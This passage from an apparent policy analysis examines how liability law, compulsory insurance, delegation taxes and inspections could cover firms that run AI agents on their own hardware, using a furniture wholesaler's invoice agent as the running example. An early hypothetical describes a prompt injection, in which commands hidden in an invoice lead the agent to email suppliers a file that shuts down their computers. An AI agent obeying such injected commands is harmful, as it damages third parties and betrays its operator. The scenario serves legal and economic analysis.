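The AI Act places few requirements on the wholesaler's invoice agent because paying suppliers is not on its high-risk list. Under liability law, anyone the agent harms can sue whether or not the task is listed, so a firm that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to keep a clerk checking payments even if no inspector ever visits. The threat of a lawsuit has much less effect on firms with few assets, and none when no court can trace the harm to a particular firm.

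### The judgment-proof problem

The wholesaler itself would pay for most of the agent's likely mistakes. If the agent pays for the same forty chairs twice, the wholesaler loses the money, so it has a reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. Liability matters when other people are harmed. Suppose a criminal hides commands in an invoice, and the agent follows them and emails the other suppliers a file that shuts down their computers, costing them $5 million.

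Suppose a clerk who reviews the agent's work costs $40,000 a year, and dropping the review adds a 2% yearly chance of such an accident. Dropping it would then save the firm $40,000 a year but cause other people an average of $100,000 a year in extra harm. If victims can trace half of these accidents to the firm, its expected liability (the average it would pay per year) is $50,000. That is more than the clerk costs, so the firm keeps the clerk.

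A firm with only $200,000 in assets would choose differently. A court could order it to pay $5 million but could collect only $200,000.

| | Firm that can pay $5 million | Firm with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved each year by dropping the review | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Average extra harm to others each year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Most that a court can collect | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Expected liability each year | $50,000 | $2,000 |
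| Cheaper choice | Keep the reviewer | Drop the reviewer |

Lawyers call the second firm judgment-proof, because it has too little money for a judgment against it to matter much. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled the consequences for accidents mathematically. In his model, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and also take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

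In the example, a firm needs at least $4 million in assets before the clerk is worth keeping, since a 1% chance of losing $4 million costs $40,000 on average. The wholesaler, with its stock and warehouse, could have more or less than that. It could also put the agent in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, because courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. But an owner who would lose the whole business might be more cautious than the business's $200,000 in assets suggests.

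The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is 1% with the clerk and 3% without, and victims again trace half of the accidents. Under strict liability, the clerk cuts the firm's chance of having to pay from 1.5% to 0.5%. Under negligence, the clerk cuts it to zero, so a firm with about $2.7 million already has enough to lose to justify the clerk. This assumes that judges would consider it careless to run the agent without a clerk. They might use the AI Act's oversight duties as a guide.

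Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish between a firm's limited ability to pay and the chance that it never has to pay. Courts could make up for untraced accidents by awarding higher damages. If victims trace half of all accidents to the firm responsible, doubling the damages would bring the solvent firm's expected liability to the full $100,000, but the small firm's would still be $2,000.

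Running the agent privately could make accidents harder to trace, because no provider has a record of what the agent did. If victims traced fewer than 40% of the accidents, even the solvent firm would save money by dropping the clerk. But here the emails would come from the wholesaler's own address, so the suppliers would know whom to sue. Their main difficulty would be proving that the missing review caused their loss.

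### Who would have to pay?

The operator is the obvious party to sue, because an agent is not a legal person and owns nothing. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare.

Victims might also sue the firm that tuned the model or packaged it with tools, or the developer that published the weights. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of the website software Drupal argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controlled. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, product builders for permissions and human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. On that view, the wholesaler would bear most of the responsibility for a self-built invoice agent, because it connected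 the agent to the email account and let it act without a clerk.

Cooley warns that a self-hosting firm may have nobody to cover its losses, but a firm that uses a provider may have little protection either. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest builders of agents has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

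### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date so that the rules cover products first sold or used after 8 December that year. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its implementing law, while ten other countries had published drafts.

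The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who gives away an agent program is not liable under the directive. A company that builds that program into a product and sells the product is liable for defects in the volunteer's code.

It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a company such as Alibaba that publishes weights for free. The directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge in the course of its commercial activity. But posting free and open-source software in a public repository does not in itself count as putting it on the market. A court might have to decide whether a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service is acting commercially.

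Anyone who substantially modifies a product and sells it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee, and also creates a new risk or increases an existing one. Removing a model's safeguards might qualify. Someone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the wholesaler could be the manufacturer of its own agent.

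Even so, the directive would not help the suppliers whose computers stopped working. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work, and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the gap with JPMorgan Chase's October 2026 warning that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses themselves. The suppliers would have to rely on national contract and negligence law.

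The directive's rules on evidence could still be useful against people who run agents privately. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A firm could not escape an injured person's claim simply because the only logs were on its own computer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have given similar help in claims based on fault. Such claims can cover more kinds of loss. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one parliamentary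 committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. However, the AI Act relies on duties and fines and gives victims no right to compensation. The socialists and Greens mainly wanted AI companies to pay, whereas the suppliers would most need help claiming against the wholesaler.

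### American cases and bills

The best-known American cases also concern companies that provide AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, both about teenagers who killed themselves after forming close relationships with chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the Garcia case go ahead and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of the claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

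In both cases, the companies ran the chatbots on their own servers. If a teenager had used a downloaded model on a home computer, the developer could not have seen the conversations or stopped them. A family could still argue that the model was badly designed, but the developer could reply that someone had altered it after release.

Bills in Congress divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Reason magazine objects that such rules would divert money and time from keeping the United States ahead in AI.

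Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would cover financial harm, which the EU's directive excludes, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. A wholesaler that tuned an open-weight model on its own records might therefore be liable as a developer.

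The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, comes closest to covering privately run agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would apply no matter whose computer the agent uses. But the bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that makes a careless payment.

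Developers would also be liable under that bill if they knew an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Courts would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable. If they decided it was not, companies might stop publishing weights for capable models, even though the bill does not ban this.

Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat released another draft on 7 October meant to make it easier to sue developers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but on 1 December Lau and colleagues still found it unclear what the party would do about AI.

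### How compulsory insurance could help

A government could deal with judgment-proof firms by requiring everyone who runs certain agents to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay the $5 million, so it would have a reason to care whether the firm kept its clerk.

In the example with accident risks of 1% and 3%, an insurer would expect to pay out $25,000 a year for a firm with a clerk and $75,000 for a firm without one. If the insurer set premiums at those levels, the firm with $200,000 in assets could save $50,000 on insurance by spending $40,000 on the clerk. The insurer could also refuse to cover the agent without a human check.

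The small firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily. Of the $5 million in cover, $4.8 million would pay for damages that nobody could have collected from the firm anyway, so 96% of the premium would bring it no benefit. In Shavell's model, firms with assets below a certain level choose not to insure.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, shows that an insurance mandate improves care only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If the insurer could not tell whether the clerk was reviewing payments, it would charge the same premium either way. The firm would save $40,000 by dropping the clerk and, with insurance, would no longer risk even its own $200,000. Shavell also warns that a mandate can shut out firms with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

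Private hardware is less of an obstacle for an insurer than for a regulator, because an insurer can make access to a firm's computer a condition of cover, while a regulator needs legal powers to look inside it. The insurer could ask the bank for the clerk's approval times or send false invoices through the system. But a premium of a few hundred dollars would not pay for such checks, so an insurer might rely on a questionnaire instead.

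Insurers already have this problem with cyber insurance. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, saying that the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with an extra login check. The customer agreed to the cancellation. Under a compulsory scheme, cancelling the policy after an accident would leave the victims unpaid, so the law would probably have to make the insurer pay them. The insurer could then try to recover the money from its customer, who might have only $200,000.

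### What insurers offer now

Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause that would exclude almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management cover.

Part of the concern is that many customers could make claims at once. An insurer can usually cover a warehouse fire because other warehouses don't burn down on the same day. But thousands of firms may use the same model, and one flaw could affect all of them. Open weights may make this problem worse, because a provider can fix a hosted model for every customer at once, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies.

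Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI failures through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched with a plan to combine insurance for agents with safety standards and audits. Such audits are less reliable when the customer runs the agent privately, because the customer can replace the model or remove the approval step after the audit.

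These policies suggest that insurers can price some of the risk, but a mandate would require them to do so for a whole economy. If the government required insurance and no insurer would cover a small firm's private agent, the mandate would effectively ban that agent.

### Proposals for larger risks

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 using liability to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there may be no courts left to order payment. He therefore suggests that when AI causes an accident that could have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for that larger risk. For example, if an accident cost $1 million but carried a one in a thousand chance of costing $100 billion, the extra damages would be $100 million. He would combine this with strict liability for especially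 dangerous AI activities and with compulsory insurance.

This could change how a large developer behaves before it releases a model, but it would do little to deter the firm with $200,000, which can pay neither the $1 million nor the $100 million.

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed rules aimed more directly at operators. Anyone operating a high-risk AI system would have been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other harms, and would have had to carry insurance. The Commission did not adopt the plan. Because it made the operator liable, it could have covered a self-hosting firm as easily as a provider's customer, provided that the agent counted as high-risk.

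### What uninsured drivers suggest

Car insurance gives some idea of how many people would ignore such a mandate. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have it, and cars are easy to check because they have number plates, owners must register them, and police can stop them. Even so, the Insurance Research Council, an industry-funded group, estimated that 15.4% of American drivers were uninsured in 2023. The council bases its estimate on how often insured people claim for injuries caused by uninsured drivers, compared with injuries caused by insured ones.

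The council estimated that the rate in 2019 ranged from about 3% in New Jersey to 29% in Mississippi. Enforcement may explain some of this variation, but so may income and the price of insurance.

Britain checks its vehicle register against a database of insurance policies, and can fine the registered keeper of an uninsured car even if nobody has seen it on the road. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, has estimated that around 300,000 vehicles on British roads are uninsured, less than 1% of all registered vehicles. The British and American figures come from different methods, but a full register clearly makes uninsured vehicles easier to find.

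Governments have no similar register of agents, and licensing operators would be one way to create it. Without one, the share of firms that ignored the mandate could well exceed the share of American drivers who are uninsured, which is roughly 15%. Many of those firms would probably have few assets, because such firms gain the least from insurance. Still, most American drivers do buy insurance, so widespread evasion would not make the mandate useless.

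### Harm without a victim who can sue

Even with better insurance, liability would cover only damage that a court can identify and attribute to someone. If the wholesaler's agent shuts down a supplier's computers, the supplier can show what it lost. But if the wholesaler lays off its clerk because the agent pays every invoice correctly, the clerk usually has no claim for damages, since courts do not generally treat lawful cost-cutting as a wrong.

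The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is even harder to bring to court. No single wholesaler causes it, and the outcome would be the same if any one of them had kept its clerk. It may affect nearly everyone, and each person loses a small amount of political influence that no court can put a monetary value on.

Courts have sometimes dealt with harm that had many possible causes. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed women to sue makers of DES, a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, even though the women could not tell which company had made the pills. Each company could be liable according to its share of the market. Courts could conceivably divide responsibility for lost human influence in the same way, according to how much each firm delegates. But the women in that case had cancer and other injuries that doctors could diagnose, and were missing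 only the name of the company.

Liability also becomes a weaker reason to keep people involved as agents improve. In the first example, the solvent firm keeps its clerk only if dropping the clerk's review would add at least 1.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident. If a better model reduces the added risk to 0.5 points, the firm's expected liability falls to $12,500, and it saves money by dropping the clerk. Under accident law, that is the right decision, because the clerk costs $40,000 and now prevents only $25,000 of harm. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would lose their roles through decisions like this one.

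### Could a tax on delegation do better?

The government could tax delegation without identifying a victim or proving that a particular firm caused harm. It could charge every firm for the decisions it delegates, much as it might charge factories for each tonne of pollution. In theory, the rate would equal the damage that each extra delegated decision does to human influence. Nobody knows how to measure that damage, so legislators would have to choose a rate based on how much delegation they were willing to accept.

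They would also have to choose something to measure.

| What the government taxes | Who could report it for a private agent | Would keeping the clerk reduce the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Only the firm itself | No |
| AI chips | The shop or manufacturer | No |
| Payments without human review | The bank could count payments, but not reviews | Yes |
| Profits instead of wages | The firm's accounts and payroll | Yes, because wages would carry less tax |

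A token tax would be easy to collect from providers, but a firm running a model on its own hardware would have to report its own use. The tax would also apply to all use, supervised or not. At $11 per million tokens, 22 times the hosted price assumed earlier, the wholesaler would owe about $40,000 a year whether or not a clerk reviewed every payment, so the tax would give it no reason to keep the clerk. At the same rate, AT&T would owe about $180 million a year, some of it for call summaries that involve no decisions.

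A tax on chips would be harder to avoid, because shops could collect it at the time of sale. However, people who buy cards for games or film editing would pay it too. To affect the wholesaler's decision, the tax would have to be many times the card's $2,500 price, and it would not apply to cards people already own.

Of the possible taxes, one on each payment that nobody had reviewed would be closest to a limit on delegation. The wholesaler makes 73,000 payments a year, so a tax of 55 cents per payment would cost it about as much as the clerk. The bank could count the payments, but to tell which ones had really been reviewed, the tax office would need the same evidence as an inspector enforcing a sign-off rule.

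Even so, a tax might give firms less reason to cheat than a strict rule would. Under a sign-off rule, a wholesaler that hides its agent saves the $40,000 cost of the clerk. With a tax of 20 cents per payment, hiding the agent saves $14,600. But at that rate an honest wholesaler would also drop the clerk and pay the tax, so the tax would limit delegation less than the sign-off rule.

Governments could discourage automation without monitoring agents by changing how they tax wages and profits. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued in 2020 that the American tax system encourages too much automation, because it taxes labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose payroll taxes make up $8,000 of the clerk's $40,000 cost. If the government removed them and raised taxes on profits instead, the clerk would cost $32,000. The solvent firm would then keep the clerk as long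 as the added risk was at least 1.28 percentage points, down from 1.6.

This change would work equally well for hosted and private agents, since the tax office already sees payroll records and company accounts. But it would be poorly targeted, because the government would give up revenue on every worker, including the many whose jobs no agent could do, to keep a smaller number of people involved in decisions.

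Both kinds of tax could also undermine the argument for them. A government that raised much of its revenue by taxing delegation would have a reason to want more of it. If it cut taxes on wages and relied more on taxing profits, it would depend less on people's work for revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues consider that dependence one of the reasons states look after their citizens.

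## Would the delegation that matters happen in organisations that can be inspected?

A tax or limit on delegation doesn't have to reach everyone. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the total amount of delegation, and most of an economy's output comes from firms with auditors, bank accounts and staff who might disclose what the firm does. If those firms also do most of the delegating, a government could miss every hobbyist and still slow the overall shift to AI. Tax collection is the best-measured comparison, and it supports part of this argument, because large firms evade less tax than small ones. But that is mainly because employees and outsiders know what large firms earn, and a firm that replaces its staff with agents leaves fewer people who know what it is doing.

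### How much large firms produce

EU statistics define a large firm as one that employs at least 250 people. *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that there are 55,000 of them, making up 0.2% of businesses but 51.3% of turnover. Turnover slightly overstates their share of the economy because it includes the price of everything they bought from other firms, which value added subtracts.

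| Size of firm | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 people | 99% | 48% | 35% |
| 50 to 249 people | 0.8% | 15% | 17% |
| 250 people or more | 0.2% | 36% | 48% |

The value-added shares are for 2021 and come from EUbusiness. Eurostat (2025) gives the same 35% share for firms with fewer than 50 people in 2023. The furniture wholesaler, with sixty staff, belongs to the middle group. EU accounting rules generally require an audit once a company exceeds two of three limits: 50 employees, €10 million in turnover and €5 million in assets. The wholesaler needs an audit because it exceeds the employee limit and its turnover is €25 million.

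American employment is more concentrated. An older count by Lundeen and Pomerleau of the Tax Foundation found that firms with over 500 employees were 0.4% of all firms and employed 50.6% of private-sector workers. Large firms also pay more per person, and the US Small Business Administration has put their share of private payroll at about 60%.

Inspection is practical if the delegation that matters is concentrated in large firms. If an inspector can complete 25 visits a year, as assumed earlier, 440 inspectors could visit every large firm in the EU once every five years. Visiting all 31 million businesses that often would take about 248,000 inspectors.

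### Which firms use AI

Large firms are also more likely to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Since December, use had grown among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's chart in *AI adoption by firm size* shows the same pattern in August.

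*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper that uses a more detailed version of the survey from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Firms that used AI were therefore about twice as large, on average, as those that did not. The share using AI reached 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Banks and insurers already have supervisors who can read their records, and the firms best able to run their own models, such as AT&T and BNP Paribas, are among the easiest to inspect.

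These surveys measure AI use and provide little information about delegation. A firm counts as a user if it applied AI to any business function in the past two weeks, even if a person checked everything the AI produced. Two-thirds of these firms said AI only helped their staff with tasks. A five-person firm that lets an agent run its accounts delegates more of its work than a bank whose staff ask a chatbot to summarise reports, but each counts as one user.

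### What makes taxpayers honest

The best evidence on tax cheating comes from a Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and four other economists describe in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011). They drew a representative sample of over 40,000 individual taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

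The audits compared income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, reports to the tax office with income that only the taxpayer reports, which includes much of what self-employed people earn. In an earlier version of the Danish study, people evaded tax on 0.3% of third-party-reported income and 37% of self-reported income. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was only about 2%. Nearly nine-tenths of the evasion came from the remaining 5%.

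American figures are similar. The IRS, the US tax agency, finds that people misreport 1% of income when the payer reports it and withholds the tax, which means sending the tax to the government before paying the worker. The share is 6% when the payer reports the income but does not withhold tax, and 55% when there is little or no outside reporting. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* dates the 1% figure to 2014–2016.

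Penalties cannot explain a gap that wide, because American law sets broadly the same penalties for hiding wages and for hiding business profits. In Denmark, audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report, but had no effect on the income that employers and banks had already reported. Even so, evasion remained far higher on self-reported income than on income for which the tax office had an independent record.

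Some of the gap may exist because people who want to cheat choose to be self-employed. An experiment in Chile partly addresses this concern by comparing different transactions. Audit threats had much less effect on sales that both the buyer and the seller report, which suggests that firms were already reporting those sales honestly because there was a second record.

The wholesaler's bank can confirm its payments but not whether a clerk reviewed them. If a law only required the wholesaler to declare that its clerk reviews payments, the declaration would be like the income that Danes reported without a third party to confirm it. Requiring the bank to record each approval would be closer to third-party reporting.

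However, researchers in Ecuador found that third-party information has less effect when taxpayers can adjust another figure that is harder to check. The wholesaler's equivalent would be how carefully its clerk reviews each approval.

### Why large firms find it hard to keep a secret

A firm and its employees could defeat third-party reporting by agreeing to report the same false wages and sharing the tax they saved. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, who also worked on the Danish study, built a model in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2015) to explain why this rarely happens in large firms.

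In the model, a large firm needs accurate books to run its business, so many employees know the true figures. Any of them might reveal the books to the government because of a quarrel, a guilty conscience or a mistake. An audit then finds everything, and the cheats owe the tax plus a fine. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of revealing the books. The chance that at least one does is 1% in a one-person firm, 45% in a firm of sixty and over 99% in a firm of 500.

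Cheating on tax pays only while the expected bill is smaller than the tax saved. A firm with N employees, each with a chance ε of revealing its books, complies once (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup> ≤ θ/(1 + θ), where θ is the fine as a fraction of the unpaid tax. If ε is 1% and the fine equals the unpaid tax, firms with at least 69 employees comply. If the fine is a fifth of the unpaid tax, the threshold rises to 179. A company with 500 staff would comply under either fine. To deter a one-person firm, the government would have to collect a hundred times the unpaid tax, including the tax itself.

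Rewards for informants make the secret even harder to keep. The American programme that Kleven and colleagues describe pays informants 15% to 30% of the money recovered in cases above $2 million. If seven people share the proceeds of cheating equally, each gets about 14%, so a 15% reward gives any of them a reason to inform on the rest.

Random audits of Danish firms fit the model's main prediction. Auditors detected evasion worth 4.7% of revenue among firms with no employees, and the rate fell steeply with firm size. The true rate among the smallest firms was probably higher, because auditors find less when a business keeps few records. A study of payroll taxes in Mexico also found that third-party enforcement works better with larger firms. Neither result proves that informants are the reason, since large firms also deal more with banks, investors and other businesses that hold records.

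### What happens when agents replace the informants?

The model depends on how many people know about the cheating, and total headcount is a poor guide to that. Kleven and colleagues also consider a version in which only those involved know, so the firm limits its cheating to a few people. They suggest this is why large companies evade tax mostly through complex shelters that only a handful of accountants understand.

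A small group can easily keep secret that an agent is unsupervised. The wholesaler's drivers and warehouse staff know whether the chairs arrived, but not whether anyone checked the invoice. Only the clerk, the director and whoever looks after the computer would know that. The table applies the model's arithmetic to groups of different sizes, again assuming a 1% chance that each person talks in a given year.

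| People who know | Chance that someone talks | Total penalty needed, as a multiple of what the firm saves |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 33% | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 3% | 34 |

Suppose a large retailer has 40 people in its accounts department and replaces all but three of them with agents. A penalty that used to be sufficient would have to rise about elevenfold to have the same effect. The retailer may still employ thousands of people and, judged by its total headcount, look like a firm that cannot keep secrets.

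On the other hand, the people who do know have more reason to talk than they would in a tax fraud. In the model, employees get a share of the unpaid tax, so they lose something by informing. When a firm replaces its clerk, the owner keeps the saving and the clerk loses a job. Kleven and colleagues note that laid-off employees have less to lose by reporting an employer, and that Japan uses this by letting them claim unemployment benefit even if their employer never paid the contributions. The government then uses the claims to find employers that evaded the contributions. A law on delegation could also offer a reward. If it copied the AI Act's maximum fine, which would be €750,000 for the wholesaler, a 15% reward would be €112,500, or more than two years of the clerk's pay.

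But a former clerk can only describe how the firm worked when she left, so she will not know if the agent's tasks change later. A firm that uses agents instead of clerks from the start has no former clerk who could describe how it works.

So far, few firms have lost their informants. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI, but firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to have cut jobs. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if firms lose informants as they delegate more. The hopeful argument is therefore stronger today than it would be in an economy that had delegated most of its office work, and a government that wanted to rely on informants would do better to start early.

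### One-person companies with many agents

In a business with no employees, the owner may be the only person who knows what has been delegated to an AI agent. According to the Census Bureau, the United States had 29.8 million such businesses in 2022, with total receipts of $1.7 trillion, an average of $57,000 each. American GDP was about $26 trillion that year, so these businesses produced less than 7% of it even if they bought nothing from anyone else.

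Those figures predate capable agents, which could let one person run a much larger business. Kleven and colleagues argue that the growth of firms made modern taxation possible. In their model, firms grow because a larger workforce is more productive, but some stay smaller than is efficient because a small firm can evade tax. If agents let three people produce what sixty do now, a firm would give up much less output by staying small, and the century-long trend toward larger firms, which has helped tax collectors, could reverse. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

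A one-person company would still be visible through its finances. Suppose the owner of the furniture wholesaler replaced all sixty staff with agents and contractors and kept the turnover of €25 million. The bank and the tax office would still see that money passing through, and turnover per person would rise from about €417,000 to €25 million, a jump that would stand out to a tax inspector.

However, the company would escape some duties, because many laws apply only to firms with a certain number of workers. It would no longer have to provide the internal whistleblowing channel that EU law requires of firms with 50 or more workers. It would also fall below one of the three audit thresholds, so it would need an audit only if it had more than €5 million in assets. A limit on delegation based on turnover or payments would avoid this problem.

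Some supporters of limits might also want inspectors to look for unusually high output per employee. This would catch the one-person wholesaler but not a wholesaler that replaced only its invoice clerk, because going from 60 staff to 59 raises output per person by just 1.7%. Industries also differ too much for a single standard. Large EU firms average about €333,000 of turnover per worker, which is less than the wholesaler's figure with its full staff, because wholesalers resell expensive goods. Value added per worker, compared with similar firms, would be a fairer measure, and tax offices can estimate it from value-added tax (VAT) returns. However, a high figure might reflect better equipment, such as forklifts, rather than the use of AI agents.

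### Could large firms buy delegated work from small ones?

A large firm that obeys the limit could still hire a small contractor that does not. Tax evasion is a precedent. Kleven and colleagues point out that firms can avoid some taxes by buying services such as cleaning from small providers, which may not keep proper books and can therefore charge less.

Suppose the large retailer closes its accounts department and hires a three-person bookkeeping firm that runs its agent on a gaming graphics card. If 200 of the retailer's employees would have known about an unsupervised agent, now only three people would. On the table's figures, the chance that someone talks falls from 87% to 3%. This could happen without the retailer intending it, because a contractor that pays no clerks can bid low and the retailer may accept the lowest bid.

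VAT shows how a large customer can make it hard for small suppliers to hide sales. A business pays VAT on its sales minus its purchases, so it has a reason to record every purchase. If a small supplier hides a sale to a large retailer, the retailer's records will still show it. Kleven and colleagues conclude that a small business cannot evade VAT on its sales into a supply chain if there is a large firm further along.

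This works less well for delegation. The retailer's books record what it paid the bookkeeper, which is what the tax office needs to know, but not whether a person or an agent did the bookkeeping. The law would have to require the retailer to find out.

One way is to make customers responsible for their contractors. Germany, for example, makes main contractors liable for minimum wages that their subcontractors fail to pay. An unpaid worker has good reason to bring a claim, but nobody has a claim when an agent pays invoices correctly, so the retailer would have to check for itself by asking for approval logs or visiting the contractor's office. A retailer with 2,000 suppliers would probably send most of them a form to sign.

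For payments, the law could avoid the problem by attaching the duty to the bank account. The contractor's agent could prepare each payment, but an employee of the retailer would have to release it. This would not help with work the retailer never sees, such as a recruitment agency's decision about which applicants to leave off a shortlist.

### Work that looks the same whoever did it

A shortlist, contract or market report rarely shows whether a person wrote it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the most common tasks for generative AI were writing, analysing documents and searching for information, and the results of all three can look like human work.

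This creates a difficulty even inside large firms, because employees can delegate too. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Staff therefore used AI in at least 5% of firms that had not formally adopted it, and those firms employed at least 9% of workers. The survey would also miss employees whose managers did not know they used AI. If an analyst secretly lets an agent on her home computer write her reports, only she knows and she has no wish to tell anyone, so working for a large employer does not make the delegation easier to detect.

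Inspectors can learn more from counting decisions and staff than from reading the output. Suppose the large retailer makes 2 million payments a year. Spending one minute on each would take about 33,000 hours, or 21 clerks working 1,600 hours a year. If the retailer has four people in accounts, they could have spent a minute on at most 19% of the payments. Inspectors can get the number of payments from the bank and the number of employees from payroll records, so the estimate does not depend on the retailer's own logs. The retailer might claim that its sales staff also approve payments, but an inspector could ask them. The same method would work for job applications that arrive through an outside website.

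Computing and electricity bills are a weaker clue. A firm that ran 1,000 agents on 1,000 gaming cards would spend $2.5 million on the cards. At full power they would use 13,800 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as about 470 American homes. Both costs would appear in the firm's accounts, but a firm whose clerks review every decision could have the same bills. An inspector could use the bills mainly to choose which firms to visit, such as one whose computing costs had risen sharply while its accounts department shrank. The wholesaler's single card, at about $1,800 a year, would not stand out.

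## What share of economic output could escape?

There appears to be no widely cited estimate of how much economic output could escape a limit on delegation. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) covers a related question, how developers decide what to release under different rules on openness. A figure for users has to be built from separate pieces of evidence, and those available in late 2026 suggest between well under 1% and about 15% of output. The range is wide mainly because nobody has measured how much work runs on private machines or how many operators would break the limit.

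### Five fractions multiplied together

Suppose a law required a person to review an agent's work before it takes effect. A piece of work escapes that law if an agent can do it, an open-weight model does it well enough, the model runs where no provider sees it, and the operator ignores the law. Each condition holds for some fraction of the sector's work that meets the earlier conditions. Multiplying those four fractions by the sector's share of output gives the share of total output that escapes in that sector.

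Suppose bookkeeping makes up 1% of economic output and agents can do half of it. Suppose also that open-weight models are good enough for 80% of that half, that firms run 40% of this work privately, and that firms ignoring the law do 30% of the privately run work. With these invented figures, 1% × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.048% of output would escape, or about $1 in every $2,000.

Adding up all the sectors would give the total, but it is quicker to treat the whole economy as one sector and guess four fractions.

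| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Part of all work that agents can do digitally | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Part of that which open-weight models do well enough | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Part of that which runs where no provider sees it (the private share) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
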